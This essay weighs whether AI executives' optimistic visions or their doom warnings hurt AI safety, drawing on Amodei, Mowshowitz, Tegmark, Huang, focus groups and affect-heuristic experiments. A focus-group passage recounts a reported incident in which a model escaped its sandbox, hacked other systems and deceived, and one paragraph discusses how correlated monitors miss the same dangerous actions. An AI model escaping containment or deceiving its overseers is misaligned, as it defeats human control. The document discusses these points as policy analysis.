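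### Starting after the hardest part

Amodei's 2024 essay describes a world in which alignment has already succeeded, and critics say this leads readers to treat success as the normal outcome. This argument would apply even to a company that talked about extinction every day.

Mowshowitz made this argument in a review of Amodei's essay in *AI #86* (2024), although he liked the essay a lot and thought people should keep AI's potential in mind. He described the essay as "assuming the can opener", after a joke about an economist on a desert island who plans to open canned food by assuming he has a can opener. He warned that people could easily mistake Amodei's scenario for a baseline, meaning what will happen unless something goes wrong. In his view, alignment will fail by default, and preventing that will take a great deal of work.

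Mowshowitz also objected that Amodei didn't explain how people would keep control of AI. The omission matters most in the essay's section on government. If a few officials control the AI systems, they may be able to ignore voters, whereas an AI that refuses illegitimate orders might protect democracy. Amodei assumes that people have solved alignment and then asks whether the future will be democratic or authoritarian, but Mowshowitz thinks the answer depends heavily on how they solve it.

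Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes in the same review, was harsher. He compared the essay to describing the wonderful light shows and aircraft people could have if they could shape nuclear explosions however they liked. He argued that building the bomb isn't the hard part, and that someone who learns how big the explosion could be still knows little about how much good anyone could do with it. Mowshowitz thought the analogy went too far but had a point.

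The comparison with nuclear explosions goes too far in one respect, because companies can already steer AI well enough for millions of people to use it for ordinary work. But Habryka's argument is about much more powerful systems, and the dispute is over whether today's methods will still work on those systems.

Amodei's best defense against the charge of dishonesty is that he says in his second paragraph that he is sketching what the world might look like if everything goes right. Someone who misses this has misread him, so the charge is weak. But Amodei also calls many of his statements predictions, and Mowshowitz describes readers arguing about what he meant. One thought the essay was plainly about what a good future should look like. Another, Matthew Barnett, replied that the word "predictions" was misleading if Amodei was describing what he wanted to happen. Since attentive readers disagreed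 about this, people who read the essay quickly may well forget that it assumes everything goes right.

Suppose Amodei is 90% sure that powerful AI would cure most diseases within ten years *if* it were aligned. Someone who gives alignment a 75% chance of success should then put the chance of those cures at 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%, while someone who gives it a 20% chance should put it at 18%, even if both accept every medical prediction in the essay. A reader who remembers only the 90% is in effect assuming that alignment is certain, and so has no reason to work on it.

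Amodei's vision also assumes, less noticeably, that for five to ten years AI will remain only somewhat smarter than the best humans and the world will stay fairly recognizable. One participant in the LessWrong thread argued that this would require either surprisingly slow progress or a massive, deliberate effort to slow AI down, and that most readers wouldn't realize it. An Anthropic employee replied with several ways this could happen. In some, people go slowly on purpose, because making a more capable AI safe takes years of extra work, or because early AI systems help countries agree to stop racing. The employee didn't think leaving out wilder possibilities was dishonest, but wished the essay had made "the conditions of its prediction clearer".

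This concession helps the critics. If the good future in Amodei's essay exists because people slowed down, the essay leaves out one of the best reasons to slow down. Amodei could have used the same cures and timetable to argue for caution.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch defended Amodei by pointing to the essay's audience. In replies that Mowshowitz reprints, Critch calls it a necessary answer to the question "What future are we fighting for?" and says that such writing helps AI developers work together. He agrees that it isn't the best reading for people writing AI laws, but he thinks developers are the most important audience. They already know that alignment is unfinished, so they are less likely to mistake the vision for a forecast.

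This is a good reason to publish the essay for developers, but Amodei put it on a public website, where lawmakers could read it too. Critch also gives a 25% chance that nobody will solve the problem of controlling AI, even though he gives a 97% chance that it can be solved. Mowshowitz called the 97% absurd and pointed out that Anthropic itself has expressed much more uncertainty.

The critics' prediction is easier to test than most claims in this dispute. Researchers could ask people to estimate the chance that companies will be able to control advanced AI, before and after reading a vision of the future that assumes success. A control group would read an equally long text about AI that doesn't assume success. If the critics are right, the first group's estimates should rise, even among people who can correctly say that the vision only assumed success. Asking how much governments should spend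 on safety would show whether the higher estimates change anyone's priorities. Researchers should test developers separately, because Critch's defense depends on developers reacting differently from everyone else.

### The glittering prize

Amodei, who had already written a famous description of AI's benefits, also provided the best-known statement of why those benefits can make AI harder to control. Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilization finds it very difficult to restrain it at all, which he calls "the trap".

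Amodei thinks American policymakers have mostly rejected chip export limits and modest AI regulation, which he considers common sense, because so much money is at stake. AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and data centers already account for a substantial part of American economic growth. As a result, the government and the technology companies increasingly want the same things. He says the companies have become reluctant to criticize the government, while the government supports extreme policies against regulating AI. He expects the pressure against regulation to grow, and imagines AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year and making some people trillionaires.

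To use this passage as an argument against positive visions, such as essays about curing cancer, a critic has to add the claim that publicity makes the prize look bigger to the people who decide. That is plausible for a legislator who had never thought about what AI could do for medicine, but less so for an investor who can read a company's accounts. Amodei also argued in 2024 that the market would deliver most of the benefits without his help, and if so, the temptation would exist without his essay.

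The "prize" also differs from person to person. A patient wants a cure, an investor wants revenue and a general wants military superiority. Describing a cure may make patients impatient with anything that delays it but have no effect on the general. Amodei's video for investors in November 2026 appealed to two of these groups at once by promising cures to people who might buy shares. As the arithmetic of the stakes showed, a larger prize makes a greater risk acceptable when the alternative is never building powerful AI, but it often has little effect on how long it is worth waiting.

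Another reply is that restraint is more practical than Amodei suggests. Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company stops, others will build it nearly as fast. If all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, disagreed before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to openparliament.ca, he praised AI chief executives for acknowledging the risks but said they were mistaken to think nobody could stop the race. He wanted governments to focus on computer chips, because nobody could continue at anything like the current pace without huge numbers of them and the energy to run them.

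Amodei also sees chips as the best means of control, but he would deny them only to authoritarian countries, for a few years, so that democracies could use their lead to build AI more carefully, while Krueger would limit everyone. They therefore disagree more about what governments will accept than about whether the technology can be controlled. Amodei, Altman and Musk all had a great deal to gain from AI when they called for pacing it, so a person can badly want those gains and still ask for limits, at least in public.

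Telling people that AI is too great a prize to resist might weaken their sense of urgency about safety. A voter who believes that no restraint can work has little reason to demand any. Amodei tries to avoid this by ending his essay with encouragement, but someone who accepts his account of the trap could reasonably conclude that people can't control what happens.

The argument about the prize is largely about officials and investors, so an experiment on ordinary readers can't settle it. A better test would give legislators' advisers briefings on AI that differ only in how much they cover its benefits, then ask the advisers to choose among several safety laws. Studying real votes is harder because lawmakers who hear the most about AI's benefits may also receive the most money from AI companies, and the two effects would be difficult to separate.

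### What rivals hear

Governments competing with the United States can also read what American AI companies publish. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the researcher Haydn Belfield raised this problem with the "entente", Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies. He said that other countries might not give up as Amodei hopes, and could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or blockades. He caricatured the plan as telling the Chinese Communist Party about a long-term scheme for containment and regime change, and politely asking it not to get upset.

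Belfield objects to announcing a plan for dominance. A prediction that AI will cure Alzheimer's disease threatens no government. But Amodei proposed a share of the benefits as the reward for supporting the coalition, so a foreign official could see the promise of cures as part of the threat.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, attacked the same plan in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). "Hopium" is slang for false hope that people take like a drug, in this case the hope that companies racing to build AGI will learn to control it in time. Tegmark criticizes the belief that a country can scale AI up quickly, win and stay in control. He doesn't argue that promises to investors or essays about AI's benefits cause the race.

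Tegmark calls the contest to build AGI a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race comes out stronger than its rival, but he expects disaster for both sides, whichever builds AGI first, because people are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West pursues Amodei's strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

Tegmark gives several reasons to doubt that anyone will solve the problem of controlling AGI in time. Most alignment work trains language models not to *say* harmful things, which is different from training them not to *want* harmful things. The first AGI will probably combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. Leading companies also spend far less on control than on making AI more capable. He challenges anyone who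 disagrees to publish a plan. If a company says it has one but must keep it secret from competitors, he thinks it is lying, because even a company that loses the race would rather see its rival control AGI than see AGI take over the world.

Some of this evidence is now two years old, and the argument depends on how alignment research has gone since. The point about secrecy is also weaker than Tegmark suggests, since a company might keep its method secret because it expects to win or because the method would also help competitors build more capable systems.

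A simple example with invented numbers can show how promises affect a race. Suppose two countries can both hold back and enjoy safer kinds of AI, worth 40 to each, or either can rush to build an AGI worth 100 to whoever gets it first. If the AGI escapes control, everyone gets nothing. A country that expects its rival to hold back should race only if the chance of the AGI staying under control is above 40%, because only then is the expected value of racing more than 40.

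Now suppose an essay persuades the government that AGI is worth 200. The government should then race if *a* is above 20%, which means accepting a riskier race than before. But if the essay also persuades it that the safer AI is worth twice as much, the threshold returns to 40%. In this example, publicity about AI's benefits encourages racing only when it makes winning look better relative to holding back.

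Tegmark would say that *a* is very low and that safer AI is worth nearly as much as AGI, so nobody should race. Amodei worries that the rival won't hold back. One commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought the crux was whether losing control to AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter guessed that Amodei gives a 5–25% chance of AI causing doom, but a 50–75% chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody intervenes. Someone with those beliefs could want to race while taking alignment seriously. Another commenter objected that the way to win is to reach an agreement, which is much harder than refusing to play, and that countries had already struggled to make effective treaties on nuclear weapons and climate change.

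To find out whether promises make rivals race, historians would need to know what officials read and when they changed their plans. A new AI budget soon after a famous essay wouldn't be enough evidence, because the officials might have been responding to a new model or to the other side's spending.

Tegmark also publicizes AI's benefits. He calls the potential of *tool AI*, by which he means AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals, "dramatically underrated". He says it can transform medicine, prevent road deaths, help stabilize the climate and give people customized education. He wants governments to allow any tool that meets national safety standards, and to forbid AGI until its developers can give quantitative guarantees like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Companies would then have a strong incentive to solve the control problem, because they couldn't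 sell AGI until they did. Under such a law, the more valuable AGI looked, the more reason companies would have to spend money on safety.

The weak point in this plan is the claim that tools can deliver nearly everything people want from AI. Amodei's medical predictions are about AI that performs and directs almost all of a biologist's work, and he specifically says he doesn't mean a tool for analyzing data. Tegmark says beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. But if Amodei is right about what the cures require, Tegmark is asking some people who are sick now to give up their best chance of recovery, and they may be the hardest people to persuade to wait.

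## The case that warnings do the damage

Some people who profit from AI think warnings have set safety back more than promises have. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that frightening talk discourages the investment that would make AI safer. Amodei makes the more moderate claim that sensational warnings provoked a backlash and made it harder to address the risks.

### Huang's argument about investment

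Huang made his case on a podcast in January 2026. According to TechSpot, he said that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world. When 90% of the messages about AI are pessimistic, he argued, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer". For warnings to harm safety in this way, three things have to be true:

- warnings reduce investment in AI;
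- some of the lost money would have paid for safety;
- losing that money does more harm than the caution inspired by warnings does good.

Huang's own remarks count against the claim that warnings reduce investment. In the same No Priors conversation, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026), he was proud that the industry had invested "very aggressively" even though people had called for a slowdown two years earlier. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), he said power, chips and almost everything else were close to their limits: "You couldn't double anything, really." If builders can't get more chips or electricity, a few nervous investors will make little difference to how much they build. He also said scaring people helps some companies raise money.

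Anthropic's finances support the same conclusion. Amodei published his essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, and in February the company raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). By June it was worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Anthropic might have raised even more if Amodei had kept quiet, but investors were clearly still willing to fund it.

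Huang's argument is stronger for effects outside the AI companies. He told Stratechery that AI's falling popularity could lead Americans to adopt it too slowly, as Europe did with the inventions of the last Industrial Revolution. A hospital that distrusts AI, for example, might put off buying it. In Ma's *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (2026), he also argues that predictions of job losses could discourage graduates from becoming software engineers when the country needs more of them. Both effects are plausible, but they have little to do with funding for safety.

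Whether the lost money would have paid for safety depends on what counts as safety. Huang told No Priors that "the first part of safety is performance". A car has to work as advertised, he said, before anyone worries about a person using it as a missile. By this definition, nearly every improvement to AI is safety work, and Huang cites recent progress in getting AI to make things up less often as proof that moving fast made it better. He is partly right, because an AI that invents drug doses is dangerous, and companies that want customers have good reason to fix it. But this definition leaves out much of alignment, because a system could do every advertised task well and still have a hidden flaw.

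Huang answers that AI will become so cheap that millions of AIs can monitor each one. How well this works depends on whether the monitors make different mistakes. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If ten monitors make independent mistakes, all ten will miss the same dangerous action only once in ten billion times. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, together they will still miss 10%. Cheap computing lets developers run more monitors, but researchers still have to find out what those monitors miss.

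Huang called safety concerns legitimate and wanted AI companies to devote engineers to safety and verification, Hong (2026) reports in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. Nvidia was itself stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), according to Hong (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI doomerism*. But a company can support safety work and still devote very little of any additional spending to it.

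Whether warnings do more harm than good depends on how the money lost compares with the caution gained. Huang offers no figures for either, but suppose, for illustration, that warnings deter $10 billion of investment, and that companies would have spent 2% of it, or $200 million, on preventing harm. The warnings still help if they lead donors, governments and engineers to do more than $200 million worth of extra safety work. The other $9.8 billion would mostly have made AI more capable or more widespread, so losing it might also give safety researchers more time.

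His argument has another problem if the question is safety's priority relative to other aims. If warnings cut all AI spending by 5%, safety keeps the same share. To lower its priority, warnings would have to cut safety spending by a larger percentage than other AI spending, and it is hard to see why an investor frightened by talk of extinction would cut safety first.

Huang has also put his view more mildly. "Warning is good, scaring is less good," he said in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026). In July he granted that the warnings had done their job but said it was time for a different conversation, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026). By September he was harsher, calling predictions of catastrophe by 2030 irresponsible and putting the chance of the world ending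 in 2030 at 0%. Even if he is right about 2030, his estimate doesn't cover the risk in 2035.

### Amodei's argument about a backlash

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly, quasi-religious thinking about AI's risks. His impression is that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says the issue became polarized and therefore gridlocked, and politicians turned to AI's opportunities just as the real danger was getting closer.

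Amodei wants people to keep warning about AI's risks, but to stick to facts, admit uncertainty and ask for limited rules first. He thinks such warnings are more likely to survive changes in political fashion.

Amodei doesn't name the accounts he blames or show that they changed anyone's politics. American politicians could have shifted their focus to AI's opportunities because of the money involved, rivalry with China or the result of the 2024 election. All of these came at about the same time as the backlash he describes, so the timing can't show which one mattered.

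Huang and Amodei also fear different kinds of backlash. Huang worries that the public will turn against AI, while Amodei's essay is about politicians turning away from safety. The first could happen without the second. As Axios pointed out, doomsday talk could backfire on AI companies by encouraging voters to demand regulation. That would hurt sales but raise the priority of safety.

Amodei also does not think that leaders like himself are the main reason people dislike AI. In an August 2026 post, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, he blamed a decades-old "crisis of trust" in which ordinary people suspect companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them. He rejected a cheerful marketing campaign because most people now think it is deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work. Three months later, he promised investors that cancer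 would become a relic of the past.

Other people think that even careful talk about safety hurts. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that whenever Amodei presents Anthropic as the safe company, he implies that AI is unsafe. By the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights or maintenance work, because these might make people think of a crash. But this is advice about selling tickets, and airlines could leave safety out of their advertising because the law still required safety briefings on board. If AI companies stopped mentioning risks before comparable laws existed, customers might feel better without being any safer.

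### Do warnings polarize people or discredit the speaker?

Few studies test this directly. The closest evidence comes from Engagious, a firm that ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants used a dial to record their reactions to scripts about AI risk. In the first round, the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not.

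For the second round, the firm replaced the three men with an account of the "Hugging Face" incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them, and even conservatives grudgingly accepted some regulation. This supports Amodei's advice to rely on facts, though he was one of the people whose warnings had failed to convince conservatives.

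The incident may not explain all of the difference between the two rounds, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and acknowledged in the second version that the risks sounded like science fiction. In the first round, participants supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This makes the dispute less important, because a warning can fail to persuade people without reducing their support for the policies.

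Much blunter warnings have persuaded people in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 89 people, taken before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote the book, so the study can't show how the general public would react. But it does show that a warning with an extreme title needn't put newcomers off.

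A warning can also be weak without backfiring. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilized people least in every demographic group, while jobs and children mobilized them most. That is a reason for campaigners to talk about jobs and children, but it isn't evidence that talking about extinction made anyone care less. Neuroscience News reported that in experiments with headlines about catastrophe, people likewise stayed more concerned about present problems.

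The spread of one warning in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public had stopped listening. Fortune (2026) reported that a post by Jacob Coxon passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Since the arguments were similar, the difference probably had more to do with timing than wording. But views don't measure agreement, and people may share a post to mock it.

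A study by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they think AI research has dangerous unintended consequences, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. Warnings might have taught people to think this, or people might have noticed the consequences themselves. Menon and Zhang found that forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive did little to create urgency, but they didn't test whether the forecaster's credibility mattered, as ScienceBlog noted.

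### A more hopeful tone about jobs

In mid-2026 several company leaders became more hopeful about AI's effect on work. A year earlier Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. On May 5, Lichtenberg reported that Amodei was changing his message (*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, 2026). Amodei now argued that if AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and get far more done. Three weeks later Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about entry-level jobs, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

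The best-known account of the change is Bindley (2026), *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*, published in The Wall Street Journal on July 6, two months after Lichtenberg's article. It added Mark Zuckerberg, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jeff Bezos to the list of optimists. Other outlets then repeated the story, including PYMNTS in *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*.

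"Flipped" describes Altman better than Amodei. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that AI might still cause significant and lasting job losses, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology", according to Business Today (2026). Bindley also mentions this possibility, but only in brackets.

The economist David Autor gave Bindley two explanations for the new tone. Leaders may have noticed that the job market wasn't changing as fast as they had expected, or they may have realized that it was "simply bad business" to say their product would destroy the economy. There is evidence for both:

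- **The facts.** In a survey by the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, the share of chief executives who expected AI investments to cause large staff cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. An AI company's wish to please investors doesn't explain why so many other executives changed their minds.
- **Business.** OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026), an Italian article, says that they needed to repair the industry's reputation, and quotes a consultant who thinks no company can go public by selling the collapse of society.

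Personal safety may also have been a concern. In April, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked the industry to tone down its language while its leaders were facing personal attacks, according to Angelo (2026) in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*.

None of this is much evidence about whether people can control AI. People could keep or lose control of AI whether it takes every job or none. Altman and Amodei became more hopeful about jobs in May and called for pacing AI development in September, so a leader can become less worried about one danger while asking for more caution about another. The public may not separate the two dangers as clearly. Someone who remembers that Altman was wrong about jobs might reasonably trust him less about extinction.

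### Who gains from optimism, and who gains from fear

Critics reply that Huang has a lot to gain from optimism about AI. Nvidia's chips power much of the AI industry, so any loss of enthusiasm for AI threatens its sales. On the podcast, Huang said that companies shouldn't ask governments to regulate others, because the companies' intentions are "deeply conflicted". But he also described spending a lot of time on educating policymakers and on export controls, which directly affect what Nvidia can sell.

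Huang's defenders can answer that warnings are good for business too. If AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, investors may conclude that it is also very valuable and that only a few careful companies should build it. According to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026), Amodei repeated his warning about jobs right after Anthropic unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it, and Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Huang suspects some companies of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to keep out competitors.

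Scholars have made similar charges. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of existential risk lets technology leaders appear to be the ethical guardians of AI's future. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) goes further, claiming that the industry's elites actively encourage alarm about their own products.

If this is right, warnings harm safety by bringing AI companies too much money, whereas Huang argues that they bring too little. Both effects could be real if fear attracts investors and repels customers, which is roughly what Axios suggests. But then Huang would be wrong about investors, the part of his argument that matters most, because investors in AI companies pay for much of the safety work.

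*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether warnings caused the investment at all. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made investors excited about AI, and faster development then made people more worried. In that case, fear and investment would rise together even if neither warnings nor marketing had any effect.

A speaker's interests are a reason to look for other evidence, but they don't show that he is wrong or insincere. Statements that could cost the speaker money are more informative. Days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, which could discourage people from buying its shares. But it said the slowdown would depend on its global peers agreeing and on some way to enforce it, so Anthropic wouldn't bear the cost of slowing down until its competitors had agreed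 to slow down too.

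## Does hearing about benefits lower concern about risk?

Critics of positive visions expect people who hear about AI's benefits to think AI is safer, even if they hear nothing about its safety. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference since the 1990s, mostly with older technologies such as nuclear power. Several teams have since tested how people react to good and bad news about AI, but they rarely asked about catastrophe.

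### The affect heuristic

The more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they think it is. They tend to rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as very risky and not very beneficial. Yet among the technologies that remain in use, the risky ones tend to be useful, because people usually ban or stop using those that are both dangerous and useless.

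Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, linked this pattern to people's overall opinion of each activity or technology. For example, someone who liked nuclear power would tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, while someone who disliked it would do the reverse. Psychologists call this shortcut the *affect heuristic* because people judge both risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling, or "affect", about the technology.

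People could produce the same pattern without relying on feelings. Someone asked how risky cars are might weigh the dangers against the usefulness and report the difference. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) describes two experiments designed to separate these explanations. In the first, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, and about half of the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Hurried students have less time to weigh anything, so they should rely more on feelings and show a stronger pattern. The pattern was measured by the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. The average was −0.45 for hurried students and −0.33 for the rest. The difference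 was in the predicted direction, but only on the edge of statistical significance.

The second experiment is closer to the dispute about AI. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. Some students read only that the benefits were high, while others read that the benefits were low, that the risks were high or that the risks were low.

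The text praising nuclear power, for instance, explained that it doesn't depend on imported oil and can supply almost unlimited electricity, but didn't mention accidents or radioactive waste. The text therefore gives a reader no reason to change her estimate of the risk, but she would be expected to lower it if she judges risk by her overall feeling about nuclear power.

The average ratings mostly moved as the affect heuristic predicts. After students read that nuclear power was safe, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't argue for those benefits. Praise for a technology's benefits lowered its average risk rating in all three cases.

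Individual students were much less predictable. The texts moved the rating they were meant to change in the intended direction only half of the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. These percentages combine all four kinds of text, so they don't show exactly how often praise reduced worry. But they suggest many people can accept good news about a technology without deciding it is safer.

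Before the students read about benefits, Finucane and colleagues told them that the technologies also had some risks, which the texts would leave aside for now. Amodei opened *Machines of Loving Grace* with a similar notice. The students evidently lowered their risk ratings despite the notice they read. They might have lowered them more without it, but the study didn't test this, since no group read the same praise without the notice.

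### A larger test with the same texts

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the Oregon experiment with 1,552 adults, half of them from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They used the original texts and looked at how much people changed the rating that the text didn't address:

| What the text described | Rating it did not address | Average change |
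|---|---|---|
| High risks | Benefits | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefits | +0.74 |
| High benefits | Risks | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risks | −0.14 |

Only the third row supports the critics. People who read about a technology's benefits rated its risks 0.62 points lower afterward on a 10-point scale. Everyone in the experiment read some text, so no group shows how much ratings change when people simply answer the same question twice. If we use the people who read about low benefits as a rough substitute, the effect of reading about benefits shrinks to 0.48 points, or about 5% of the scale's range.

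Reading about risks changed people's view of benefits more than reading about benefits changed their view of risks. If AI works the same way, warnings about AI will reduce enthusiasm for its benefits more than descriptions of its benefits will reduce fear. That would give some support to Huang's complaint that warnings make people undervalue AI, but it wouldn't show whether their lower valuation is wrong.

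The result for low benefits doesn't fit the affect heuristic well. People who read that a technology had few benefits rated it as less beneficial but not as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that this kind of text may not arouse much feeling, or that people realize useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. They also mention earlier research that found no inverse relationship between risk and benefit.

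Neither team showed that feelings caused the changes. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case praise would affect both answers without changing what anyone expects to happen. The link was stronger among people in a pleasant mood, which fits an explanation based on feelings but doesn't prove it.

The critics' argument against positive visions holds if praise lowers concern, whether or not it does so through feelings. But the cause matters when applying the result to AI. How much electricity a nuclear plant produces has little to do with how likely it is to leak, whereas an AI's ability to run a laboratory is part of what could make it dangerous. Readers who think this through may find news of AI's benefits less reassuring than news of nuclear power's.

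### Messages about AI and the environment

The largest published set of results on positive messages about AI comes from an experiment on energy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 American adults into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The fifth read nothing.

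Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The positive messages raised the average by 20.5 points, and the negative messages lowered it by 29.4. So one paragraph can strongly affect what people believe about its subject.

The effect on policy views was much smaller. Positive messages reduced support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2 points on the same 200-point range, and negative messages increased it by 5.4. If positive messages had no effect, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 7% of the time (one-sided p = 0.069). That misses the usual 5% threshold, even though a one-sided test is easier to pass because it counts only changes in the predicted direction. Brodeur and colleagues list lower support for regulation among the effects of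 positive messages in their abstract, which is a stronger claim than this result justifies.

Even if the drop is real, most of the support would remain. Support for stricter regulation averaged about 42 in the group that read nothing, so a drop of 4.2 would leave readers at about 37, still well in favor of it. People could also have had a sensible reason for changing their minds. Someone who has just learned that AI may reduce emissions has less reason to want environmental rules for AI companies, but we can't tell from her answer whether she now worries less about losing control of AI.

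A change in opinions on other subjects would be a better sign of a general shift in attitude. On two such questions, only the negative messages had a clear effect. They lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, while positive messages raised them by only 1.8, a difference that could easily be chance. Negative messages also made people expect to use chatbots less over the next six months, while positive ones had no effect.

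However, after reading about AI in buildings, people said they were more likely to buy a paid chatbot subscription, by 8 points on the 200-point scale. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people treat heating-control software and ChatGPT as one thing called "AI", though the two have little in common. Critics fear that favorable views of one kind of AI will spread to others in this way, but here the spread affected what people said they would buy, not their opinions about AI's effect on humanity.

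The positive texts were also narrower, covering only buildings, while the negative ones were about AI in general, with ChatGPT as an example. That may be why only the negative texts changed opinions about humanity. A positive text about a broader benefit, such as an end to most disease, might have affected more of people's opinions about AI.

Brodeur and colleagues also tested whether the messenger mattered. Half of the texts attributed the information to a scientist and half to the news media. The choice significantly affected only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted a fridge with AI. With so many comparisons, one such result could easily be luck. Neither messenger was selling AI, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people discount the same promise when it comes from the head of an AI company.

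After reading any of the four texts, participants felt less informed about AI and the environment. Many probably hadn't known that AI could both save energy and use a great deal of it. People who have just learned that an issue is more complicated than they thought may change their minds again when they next read about it.

### News articles about AI in general

In May 2024, a different group of researchers tested broader messages on about 3,000 Americans. Some read a 426-word mock news article on how AI would improve medical diagnosis, work, public safety and education. Others read a similar-length article on how AI could harm people in the same areas, for instance by leaving students unable to write well. A control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone answered questions on seven-point scales.

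The positive article made readers more optimistic about AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life, by 0.40 points. It also moved them 0.24 points toward thinking that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, and raised their support for AI's development by 0.24 points. The negative article had larger effects in the opposite direction, of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.67 points respectively.

The answers about whether benefits outweigh risks fit the idea that praise makes AI look safer, but they don't establish it, because the question combines two judgements. Suppose a reader thinks that AI's benefits and risks are equally large, and an article then convinces her that the benefits are larger than she thought. She will say that they outweigh the risks, even if she is as worried as before. To detect the affect heuristic, researchers have to ask about risk on its own, as Finucane and colleagues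 did.

Two other questions came closer to measuring the priority people give to safety. The first was how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's development. The researchers had predicted that the positive article would make regulation seem less important, but they found no significant change. The negative article made it seem more important, by 0.21 points. The second was whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Again the positive article made no significant difference, while the negative one increased agreement by 0.31 points.

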